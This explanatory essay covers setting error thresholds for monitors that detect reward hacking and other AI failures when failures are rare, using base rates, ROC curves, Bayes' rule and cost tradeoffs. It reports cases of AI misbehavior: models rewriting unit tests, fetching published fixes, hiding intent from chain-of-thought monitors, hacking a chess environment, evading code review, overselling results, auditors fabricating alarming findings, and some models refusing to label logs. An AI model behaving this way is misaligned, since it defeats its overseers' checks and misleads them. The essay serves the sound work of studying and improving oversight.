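# Choosing operating points for AI monitors when true failures are rare

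## Monitors, flags and the vocabulary of screening tests

In AI development, a monitor is a detector that scores an AI system's reasoning or actions for signs of failure. It can be a fixed rule, a small classifier or a second AI model. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises a flag, which marks the case as suspect but may be wrong. Developers run monitors on products in use and on models still in training, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists training monitoring alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Choosing the threshold involves a tradeoff, because a lower one catches more failures but also flags more cases where nothing went wrong. The monitor's operating point is the pair of error rates that the chosen threshold produces. Doctors face the same choice with screening tests, and much of the vocabulary comes from medicine.

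### How a model learns to game its score

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes behavior that scored well more likely in later attempts. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning. Each training step used 16 prompts with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 256 rollouts. On coding problems, a rollout earned 3.0 for passing the unit tests, which are short programs that check the code, and 0.5 for code that compiled. The researchers left a loophole that let the model redefine the function that runs the tests so that everything passed. Around the time this trick became common, honest attempts solved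 roughly 35% of the problems. An honest rollout therefore earned the 3.0 about one time in three, while a rollout that overwrote the tests could earn it every time. Nobody had prompted the model to cheat, but once a few rollouts used the trick, training reinforced it just as it would a good solution.

This is reward hacking, which means obtaining a high training score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) pooled eleven public datasets of such behavior and sorted it into six categories. The behaviors range from padding an answer with superlatives and agreeing with whatever the user believes, to hardcoding the expected outputs and tampering with timeouts, to rewriting the grading function and concealing where an answer came from.

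How often agents exploit loopholes depends heavily on the environment. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that before its developers added defenses, agents read the project's version history, which can contain the published fix, in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4%. Which loopholes a model finds is partly predictable. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), where an AI judge graded the answers, the best predictor combined the judge's tendency to accept a given kind of wrong answer with the model's tendency to try it.

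A successful hack scores well by definition, so the reward is little help in spotting hacks and a separate detector is needed. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that among coding answers with a reward above 0.85, 2 were genuine and 303 were exploits.

### Hacked reasoning and manipulated reasoning

Many current models write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. It can go wrong in two quite different ways.

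Hacked reasoning aims at a high score instead of at doing the task. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, shows examples of the model's reasoning next to its actions. In one, the task is to repair a bug in an astronomy library. The model's reasoning includes "Let me just look at the file directly from the GitHub raw URL", and it downloads a version that already contains the repair. Training can strengthen this habit. OpenAI describes on its alignment blog how it gave one copy of a model invented documents in which graders reward one coding style and EU law requires another, and gave a second copy documents with the two styles swapped. Over the course of reinforcement learning, the model increasingly chose the style the graders rewarded.

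In manipulated reasoning, an attacker influences the model by hiding instructions in a web page or a tool's output (prompt injection) or by adding doctored examples to the training data (poisoning). The model's reasoning may still be aimed at its assigned task and show no evidence of a plan to cheat, so a monitor for this fault has to look for outside influence.

Researchers have published a fair number of error rates for detectors of reward hacking, but very few for detectors of manipulated reasoning during training. The closest figures come from *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which tested an AI rater as a filter for poisoned reasoning traces in training data. When the rater was set to discard 2% of clean traces, it caught 4% of the poisoned ones, barely better than discarding at random. When it was set to discard 14% of clean traces, it caught 41% of the traces that attackers had made by concatenation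 and 18% of a subtler merged type. These error rates are for filtering a dataset, not for monitoring rollouts during reinforcement learning.

More figures exist for systems in use, and they vary widely. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared prompt-injection detectors on harmless tool outputs and found false alarm rates from 0% to over 90%. One product, ProtectAI v2, flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30.1% of the tool outputs in one agent benchmark, enough to halt 69% of the tasks. A detector of poisoned agent memory in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) flagged about 41% of 4,160 harmless sessions, because in practice it fired whenever an agent consulted its memory before sending a message. By contrast, a monitor for faulty or attacked reasoning in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) flagged only two of 193 clean reasoning chains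 (1.04%). Because the rates vary so much, it would be a guess to assume that a rate measured in deployment holds in training.

### What each kind of monitor sees

Some monitors apply fixed rules to recorded behavior. The monitor in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) logs a coding agent's commands, network accesses, version-control operations, opened and edited files and final patch, then searches the log for a list of risky patterns. Such rules are easy to run and inspect, but they match actions without accounting for their purpose. In the paper's review of agent behavior, about 21% of rollouts searched the project's history. In a hardened environment, those rollouts passed the tests slightly less often than average (56.6% against 60.0%), so searching the history was not helping them pass more often.

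An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity, not its text, as input. In Wong and colleagues' version, it outputs a score between 0 and 1. A probe takes little compute to run and can work before the model finishes its answer. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), a monitor of this type gave higher scores as the share of reward-hacking examples in a model's finetuning data increased. However, a probe needs labelled examples to train on, and these may not resemble the hack that appears later.

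The third option is to have an AI model read what the monitored model wrote and did. At OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues compared three such monitors in *Monitoring Monitorability*. One read only the chain of thought, another read only the actions (commands to tools, the tools' replies and the final answer), and the third read everything. The monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than the one that read only the actions, and the one that read everything did best. The chain of thought helps because it can reveal intent. A model that passes an impossible coding test must have subverted the test, but its final code may give no hint that it meant to. In one of the paper's transcripts, the model wrote in its reasoning that a trick "is arguably cheating".

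That advantage may not last. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that agents under heavy training pressure from such a monitor learned to hide their intent and kept hacking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale, but bases this on two measures it calls imperfect proxies. Some models also have no reasoning to read. Wong and colleagues trained theirs without a chain of thought, so their AI judge worked from the output. Developers can also combine types of monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with probes at the bottom, AI reviewers and investigators above them, and people at the top.

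### One thousand rollouts in a table

All the basic rates come from one small table. In an imaginary set of 1,000 rollouts, 20 are true failures, meaning they have the fault the monitor looks for. The monitor flags 65 rollouts.

| | True failure | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 16 are true positives, the 49 are false positives or false alarms, the 4 are false negatives or misses, and the 931 are true negatives. A rollout in which the model tried to do the task but got it wrong still belongs in the innocent column.

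| Rate | Other names | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | base rate | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| True-positive rate | recall, sensitivity | 16 / 20 | 80% |
| False-positive rate | one minus specificity | 49 / 980 | 5% |
| Positive predictive value | precision | 16 / 65 | 25% |
| Flag rate | | 65 / 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Accuracy | | (16 + 931) / 1,000 | 94.7% |

Accuracy is nearly useless here. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about all 980 innocent rollouts and score 98%.

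The true-positive and false-positive rates are each calculated within one column. If the number of innocent rollouts doubles, with the same mix of behavior, neither rate changes. Precision is calculated along a row, which includes both columns, so it falls as innocent cases increase. This was a problem for Guan and colleagues, who wanted to compare models that misbehave at different rates. F1, a popular measure that combines precision and recall, drops steeply when true failures become scarcer, even for a monitor that gets 99% of each column right. They instead used the true-positive rate times the specificity. For the imaginary monitor, that is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, compared with 0.25 for random flagging.

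The table also assumes that we know which column each rollout belongs in, but sometimes that is a judgment call. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes an agent that wrote code to read the answers to a coding contest, wrongly believing it had access to them. METR counted this as reward hacking but conceded that it was not clearly cheating. With only 20 true failures in the table, moving five borderline cases from one column to the other would change the prevalence by a quarter.

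### Moving the threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and the flag comes from comparing it with a threshold. Suppose the imaginary monitor scores rollouts from 0 to 10 and the table above shows a threshold of 7. Other thresholds give other tables:

| Threshold | True failures flagged (of 20) | Innocent rollouts flagged (of 980) | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
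| 9 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 1% |
| 7 | 16 | 49 | 80% | 5% |
| 5 | 18 | 147 | 90% | 15% |

The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from radar) shows a monitor's false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true-positive rate on the vertical axis, with one point for each threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. The curve for a monitor that scored at random would follow the diagonal. A good monitor's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens.

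The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a random true failure scores higher than a random innocent rollout, with ties counting as half. As the threshold falls, the curve rises by 1/20 at each true failure and moves right by 1/980 at each innocent rollout. The strip under each rightward step is as tall as the share of true failures that scored higher than that rollout, so the areas of the 980 strips add up to the average of those shares, which equals that probability. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

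### Numbers that people mix up

In the imaginary table, the false-positive rate is 5%, but 49 of the 65 flags, or 75%, are wrong. The false-positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases without a failure, whereas the share of flags that are false is the number of false alarms divided by the number of flags. Bayes' rule relates the two through the prevalence of failures. The term can cause further confusion because graders also have false positives. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, so it lets a hack through.

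Prevalence and flag rate are also easy to confuse, particularly when a developer reports that its monitor "found" something in some percentage of rollouts. The flag rate is a blend:

flag rate = prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

The imaginary monitor flags 6.5% of rollouts (0.016 + 0.049 = 0.065), and most of those involve no cheating. If the model stopped cheating altogether, the monitor would still flag 5%.

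AUROC describes a monitor's whole ROC curve, while the operating point is the point on that curve where the monitor actually runs. Quan and colleagues tested six AI models as detectors of reward hacking, and three of them had an AUROC of 0.96. At the same threshold, the midpoint of the scale, the false-positive rates of those three were 2.2% (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite), 3.5% (Qwen 3.5 Flash) and 9.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast). On 980 innocent rollouts, that would mean about 22, 34 and 92 false alarms. Grok's rate is not quite comparable because the model was taken off the market before it could be tested on one of the six datasets, but Gemini and Qwen were tested on practically identical cases.

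A developer can often fix a high false-positive rate by raising the threshold, but if false alarms score as high as true failures, a higher threshold removes both. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) studied AI classifiers that reason before they decide whether a text is unsafe or contains a hallucination. Reasoning raised their accuracy, but their false-positive rates were 15.3% and 17.3%, and their confidence in wrong verdicts rose close to certainty as they reasoned.

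For this reason, many researchers now fix the false-positive rate and measure how many failures the monitor still catches. Wong and colleagues fixed the rate at 5%. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used 2%, measured on honest passes from before the models learned to hack. One of its two coding benchmarks had only 187 such passes, so the threshold depended on about four of them. The catch rate still varied between models at the same false-positive rate. With the reasoning hidden, a monitor built on Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86% of one model's hacks on that benchmark but 61% of the hacks by a group of other models, mostly because the models had cheated on different tasks.

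## Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

In the imaginary table of 1,000 rollouts, three in four flags were wrong. There were 49 innocent rollouts for every true failure, so a small share of the innocent rollouts outnumbered a large share of the failures. The proportion of flags that are false rises as failures become rarer. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, a monitor that scores very well on a benchmark can raise dozens of false alarms for each failure it catches.

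### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged rollout is a true failure. The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the number of true failures divided by the number of non-failures. A prevalence of 2% means odds of 20 to 980, or 1 to 49.

Take N rollouts with prevalence p, and write TPR and FPR for the monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates. The monitor flags p × N × TPR true failures and (1 − p) × N × FPR innocent cases. Dividing the flagged failures by the flagged innocent cases gives the odds that a flag is right, and N cancels out:

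odds after a flag = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR]

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the prior odds, which depend on how the model behaves. TPR / FPR is the likelihood ratio, which depends on the monitor and its threshold. The imaginary monitor has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, so a flag turns odds of 1 to 49 into odds of 16 to 49, matching the flagged row of the table. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the positive predictive value, which is 16 out of 65, or about 25%.

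A flag multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor, the likelihood ratio, whatever the prevalence. For half the flags to be true, the likelihood ratio has to equal the number of non-failures per failure, which is 49 at a prevalence of 2% and 999 at 0.1%.

### What a good monitor's flags are worth

METR built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks, to check the monitors it uses on its own evaluations. To find reward hacking, METR looked into anomalous scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and ran an automated classifier. People then reviewed every candidate, which left 103 unprompted examples. METR also looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but found no natural cases, so it instructed a model to sandbag and had another model remove mentions of those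 instructions from the first model's reasoning.

The monitors were AI models prompted to classify each transcript. The best reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the true cases. Reading the agent's reasoning mattered a lot for detecting sandbagging but little for detecting reward hacking, probably because an attempted hack has to appear in the code.

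A monitor that catches 85% of failures with a 5% false-positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.05 = 17. The table shows how this monitor would perform on 100,000 rollouts at three levels of prevalence. The last column gives the false-positive rate at which half the flags would be true if the monitor still caught 85% of failures.

| Prevalence | Failures caught | False alarms | Positive predictive value | FPR at which half the flags are true |
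|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,500 | 4,500 | 65% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 850 | 4,950 | 15% | 0.86% |
| 0.1% | 85 | 4,995 | 1.7% | 0.085% |

The number of false alarms barely changes down the table, while the number of failures caught falls tenfold at each step. The last column gives the false-positive rate at which a flag is equally likely to be true or false. At 0.1% prevalence, this rate is 0.85 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.085%, which is almost 60 times lower than 5%.

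If the monitor caught all 100 failures at 0.1% prevalence, its predictive value would rise only from 1.7% to 2.0%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would nearly double the predictive value. But raising the threshold to do that usually makes the monitor miss more failures, and we can't tell how many from an AUROC of 0.96. METR sees "significant room for improvement" where reviewers can accept only a few false positives.

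A flag with a 1.7% chance of being right is still informative, because it raises the probability of a failure from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 60. Someone who read all 5,080 flagged rollouts would find 85 of the 100 failures while skipping 95% of the rollouts. Whether that is worth the reading depends on how much harm errors cause and how much effort reviews take.

A developer cannot use MALT to determine which row of the table applies. People reviewed 2,690 of its transcripts in full, and 1,676 of those (62%) show one of the labelled behaviors. At that prevalence, about 97% of this monitor's flags would be correct. METR warns that the frequency of its labels is not a meaningful base rate, because it went looking for bad behavior. METR also says the prompted examples are often obvious, so a likelihood ratio of 17 may be too high for a model that hides its intentions well.

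### Intruders and spies

Computer security has the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. The site has about two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so about 20 of the million records belong to an intrusion.

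If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share drops to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited more by how well they suppress false alarms than by how well they recognize attacks.

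The site has one security officer, who probably has other duties. Axelsson had no experiments on how such a person would respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. The officer may therefore stop investigating alarms even if there are few enough to check.

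Axelsson compared his requirement with published results and found that detectors of unusual behavior had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that matched known attack patterns came close to the requirement, but their catch rate fell sharply on new attacks.

His calculation also depends on what counts as a case. He grouped ten log records into one event, which left 100,000 events a day, and he listed the choice of unit as an open problem. That choice matters for AI monitors too, since a developer can score each action, each rollout or a whole working session. Suppose a monitor scores every action separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If a rollout contains 50 actions and the errors are independent, about 5% of innocent rollouts will receive at least one flag.

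In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) revisited the base-rate argument at the US Army Research Laboratory and found that the field had largely forgotten it. He considered a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day and a detector whose false alarms amount to 0.37% of all packets, close to the best published figures. This detector would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 an hour, the network needs roughly 147,000 analysts over four shifts. Erbacher says that only the order of magnitude matters. The problem is hard to see in research datasets because they contain far too many attacks, 40% in one he cites.

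Lie detectors illustrate the tradeoff. The US Department of Energy used polygraph tests to screen employees at its laboratories for spies, and a National Research Council committee reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The committee imagined 10 spies among 10,000 employees and a test with an accuracy index (AUROC) of 0.90, about as good as METR's best monitor for sandbagging. It calculated the results at two thresholds. The rates in the lower half of the table follow from the committee's counts.

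| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test (of 10) | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail (of 9,990) | 1,598 | 39 |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 51 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.5% | 4.9% |

A failed test is ten times stronger evidence of spying at the strict threshold than at the sensitive one, but six of the eight spies caught at the sensitive threshold now pass. Even at the strict threshold, 39 of the 41 people who fail are loyal. The strict test classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

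The committee thought that real polygraphs were less accurate than this, and it judged the choice between the two kinds of error unacceptable. It accepted that screening might deter spies or prompt confessions, since both depend on what people believe about the test. If agencies used the polygraph at all, the committee thought a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation. Doctors screen for rare conditions in the same way, following a positive result with a more accurate test, but the committee knew of no such second test for spies.

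### AI auditors on agent logs

AI auditors now read far more text than human reviewers could. After OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, METR investigated using about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long. It spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to read the transcripts and warned that these models were often unreliable. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

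That investigation prompted Hall and Thompson (2026) to rerun METR's MALT tests in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. They used two of the models METR had tested (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They also added a second dataset of risky behavior by agents working for real users. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

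For reward hacking, this beats METR's original result, but the false-positive rate is the same, so the predictive value hardly changes. The harder Hall and Thompson pushed the auditors to catch every case, the more false alarms they had to sift through. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports a 98% catch rate for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a ratio of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That means 40% of flags are true, much better than in the bottom rows of the MALT table. By Bayes' rule, this implies a prevalence of 3% to 4%, assuming a 5% false-positive rate and a catch rate between 80% and 98%. If only one log in a thousand contained misbehavior, the same auditors would raise 51 to 62 false alarms for each catch.

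Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case but are extremely useful for measuring how common misbehavior is on average. The second half of that is too optimistic for very rare failures. An estimate of prevalence comes from rearranging the formula for the flag rate:

prevalence = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

A monitor that catches 85% of failures and has a 5% false-positive rate flags 5.08% of cases when the true prevalence is 0.1%. A developer who believed the false-positive rate was 4.9% would use that flag rate to calculate a prevalence of 0.22%, more than double the true value. At a true prevalence of 10%, the same mistake changes the estimate only from 10% to 10.1%.

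### How rare are failures in practice?

With a likelihood ratio of 17, most flags are true once prevalence exceeds 1 in 18, or about 5.6%. Some published failure rates are above that threshold and others are below it.

The largest measurement from ordinary use comes from Transluce, an AI research nonprofit. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for monitor evasion and overselling. Monitor evasion means the agent weakens a review or check on its work without the user's permission, and overselling means it reports more success than the evidence supports. In the public SWE-chat dataset, severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788. In Transluce's own traffic, the rates were 0.0% of 3,671 sessions and 0.1% of 3,627. The headline figure of about 2% therefore describes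 the public sessions, and pooling both sources gives about 1.1% for each behavior.

These flag rates come from an AI judge, so some flags could be false. Claude Opus 5 applied a detailed written rubric. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed each severe verdict, arguing that the behavior was absent before deciding whether to overturn it. The rubric also required a verdict of not severe when the evidence was unclear, so the procedure probably misses some real failures.

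The judge flagged only 0.1% of sessions in Transluce's own traffic for severe overselling, so its false-positive rate there cannot have been much above 0.1%. If that rate was similar on the public sessions, nearly all of the 1.8% flagged there were real cases. But the rate may have differed, because the public sessions came from other users doing other kinds of work.

Prevalence can also vary greatly between users. According to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a single user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break. Many other sessions had no review process to evade.

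Rates are much higher in settings that leave room for cheating, such as the undefended coding environments in *LEGO-RL*, or that invite it. In *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, Ward (2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, and the older o1-preview tried to in 36% of 123 runs. Because the models could not win honestly, these figures are weak evidence of how often they would cheat on a task they could do.

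The next table applies the same monitor, which catches 85% of failures and falsely flags 5% of non-failures, to each of these published rates. It treats each rate as the true prevalence.

| Setting | Rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling, Transluce's own traffic | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Severe monitor evasion, public sessions | 1.9% | 25% |
| Reading version history, *LEGO-RL* | 4.6% to 20.5% | 45% to 81% |
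| Attempted hacks at chess, o1-preview | 36% | 91% |
| Hacks at chess, o3 | 88% | 99% |

Most alarms are therefore false in ordinary use, at least for severe failures, but not in environments with an open loophole. Failure rates may also be falling. In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. When failures become rarer, a larger share of flags are false. If hacking dropped from 1% of rollouts to 0.1%, an unchanged monitor would go from one true flag in seven to one in 60.

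The change can be even larger within a single training run. In one experiment, described in a later section, hacking rose from 0.09% to 79% of rollouts. At the start of such a run, the prior odds of hacking are about 1 to 1,110, and only 1.5% of the monitor's flags are true. By the end, the odds are nearly 4 to 1, and 98.5% of the flags are true.

In batches of 256 rollouts, the size Wong and colleagues used, the monitor would at first raise about 13 false alarms per training step and catch one real hack every five steps. Once 79% of rollouts were hacks, it would catch about 172 per step and raise fewer than three false alarms. A developer who measured predictive value late in the run would get a very high number, but it would be useless for the early steps, when hacking is still rare enough to stop before training reinforces it.

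### Do the error rates stay the same?

All these calculations vary the prevalence and hold the likelihood ratio at 17. This is a reasonable starting point for an automated monitor that scores each rollout separately, because a given hack gets the same score whether hacks occur in half of the rollouts or one in a million. The ratio can still change if the kinds of failure change along with their number. For example, as hacking spreads during a run, most hacks may come to use one trick that is unusually easy or hard for the monitor to detect.

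Human reviewers, by contrast, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too. Their targets are very rare. For example, breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

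People miss rare targets partly because their threshold for reporting one rises. Those who seldom see a target get used to answering "absent", and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how this habit can lead them to answer too quickly. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and that these bursts also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold would.

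Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at target prevalences of 10% and 50% and attributed most of the missed rare targets to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

These experiments used pictures, and people reading agent transcripts may behave differently, but someone reviewing a monitor's flags faces a similar task. With the MALT figures and a prevalence of 0.1%, only 1.7% of the flagged rollouts are true failures, which is close to the rarest condition in Wolfe's experiment. Monitor and reviewer together would catch about 60% of all failures if the reviewer missed 30% of the flagged true failures, and 79% if the reviewer missed 7%.

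For AI judges, the evidence so far points the other way. Judges sometimes read several transcripts together because, as *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) argues, some failures become visible only by comparison. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They used TRACE, a benchmark of 517 synthetic coding transcripts that software engineers checked by hand. Of these, 249 are benign. The judges saw transcripts singly or in clusters of five or ten, and the researchers set the benign share of a cluster to 25%, 50% or 90%.

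The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% in clusters. (These scores are a form of F1, not catch rates.) Claude Opus 4.5's score rose the most, by 34 percentage points from single transcripts to clusters of ten. On single transcripts, it raised no false alarms but caught very few hacks.

As the benign share of the cluster rose, every model got better at naming the type of hack. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that more benign examples help a judge separate hacks from normal work. This looks loosely like the reverse of the low-prevalence effect, in which human searchers do worse when targets are scarce. But the researchers scored naming only in cases where the judge had already detected a hack, so the result does not show that judges miss fewer hacks when hacks are rare.

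TRACE also doesn't test prevalences anywhere near low enough to cause this problem. Even in its most benign setting, one transcript in ten is a hack. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 99% of clusters of ten would contain no hack, so a judge that looked for the odd one out would have nothing to find. Its predictive value would depend mainly on how often it flagged a transcript in those clusters anyway.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) suggests that false alarms are a real danger when training AI auditors. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. Under their first reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Comparing pairs of investigations worked better, but the researchers still had to include targets without hidden behaviors to keep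 false positives low. In their best configuration, these targets made up half the training, and the auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 on avoiding false positives.

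## Setting the threshold by costs and by review capacity

Whether a developer can accept flags that are mostly false alarms depends on how much it loses by missing a failure and how many flags its staff can review. It can choose the threshold that minimizes its total loss from errors, cap the false-positive rate, or flag only as many cases as reviewers can handle.

Take a developer whose model completes 100,000 rollouts a day, of which 100 are true failures. Its monitor has three possible thresholds:

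| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Flags | True failures among added flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.2% | 50 | 200 | 250 | 20% |
| Middle | 85% | 5% | 85 | 4,995 | 5,080 | 0.72% |
| Loose | 95% | 10% | 95 | 9,990 | 10,085 | 0.20% |

The last column covers only the flags that each threshold adds to those in the row above. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 4,830 flags, of which 35 are true failures.

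### Minimizing the expected cost

Suppose a false alarm costs C_FP, a miss costs C_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a rollout has probability q of being a true failure, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of q × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this threshold and points out that it can be rational to act as if something is true even when it is probably false. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Similarly, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag every rollout with more than a 1% chance of being a failure.

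That probability has to reflect the prevalence of failures in deployment. Elkan gives a formula for converting probabilities from one prevalence to another, which in odds form just replaces the old prior odds with the new ones. Say a monitor trained on equal numbers of failures and innocent rollouts gives a rollout a 90% chance of being a failure, or odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the prior odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds become 9 to 999 and the probability is 0.9%. At that probability, this developer should leave the rollout alone. The conversion assumes that the proportion of failures has changed but that failures and innocent rollouts each look the same as they did in training.

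Many monitors produce scores that aren't probabilities at all. For those, the developer can apply the rule to the ROC curve, as Provost and Fawcett do in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. With prevalence p, the expected cost per rollout is

p × (1 − TPR) × C_FN + (1 − p) × FPR × C_FP

Lowering the threshold a little raises both rates. The extra catches save p × ΔTPR × C_FN, and the extra false alarms cost (1 − p) × ΔFPR × C_FP. The two balance when

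ΔTPR / ΔFPR = [(1 − p) / p] × [C_FP / C_FN]

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. The developer should lower the threshold until the slope falls to the value on the right side. This is the same rule as before, because the slope at any threshold is the likelihood ratio for a rollout with exactly that score, and multiplying that ratio by the prior odds gives the odds that the rollout is a failure.

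In the example, (1 − p) / p is 999. If a miss costs as much as 200 false alarms, the break-even slope is 999 / 200, or about 5. Between the strict and middle thresholds the curve has a slope of 0.35 / 0.048, or 7.3, so that step is worth taking. Between middle and loose the slope is only 2, so the developer should stop at the middle threshold. Solving for the cost ratio at each step shows when each threshold is cheapest:

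- **Strict:** a miss costs between 4 and about 137 false alarms.
- **Middle:** a miss costs between about 137 and 500 false alarms.
- **Loose:** a miss costs between about 500 and 18,000 false alarms.

Below 4, the monitor isn't worth running, and above 18,000 it is cheaper to flag everything.

If missing a failure is as bad as 100 false alarms, moving from the strict threshold to the middle one is not worthwhile. The strict threshold catches 50 failures with only 250 flags. The middle threshold catches 85, but adds 137 false alarms for each of the 35 extra failures. The average at the middle threshold, about 60 rollouts read per failure found, can mislead because it includes the 50 failures that the strict threshold already catches.

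The costs also have to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticizes the cost table of a well-known German credit dataset because it assigns a cost to refusing a good customer but not to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. The equivalent mistake with a monitor is to count the time spent reading false alarms but not the time spent reading true failures. Subtracting the cost of one review from the cost of a miss corrects this, though the correction makes little difference when a miss costs as much as hundreds of reviews.

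Few developers can say exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm (a later section covers what companies disclose), but a range may be enough. A developer who thinks a miss is 150 to 400 times as bad as a false alarm should choose the middle threshold, whatever the exact figure.

### Comparing a monitor with no monitor

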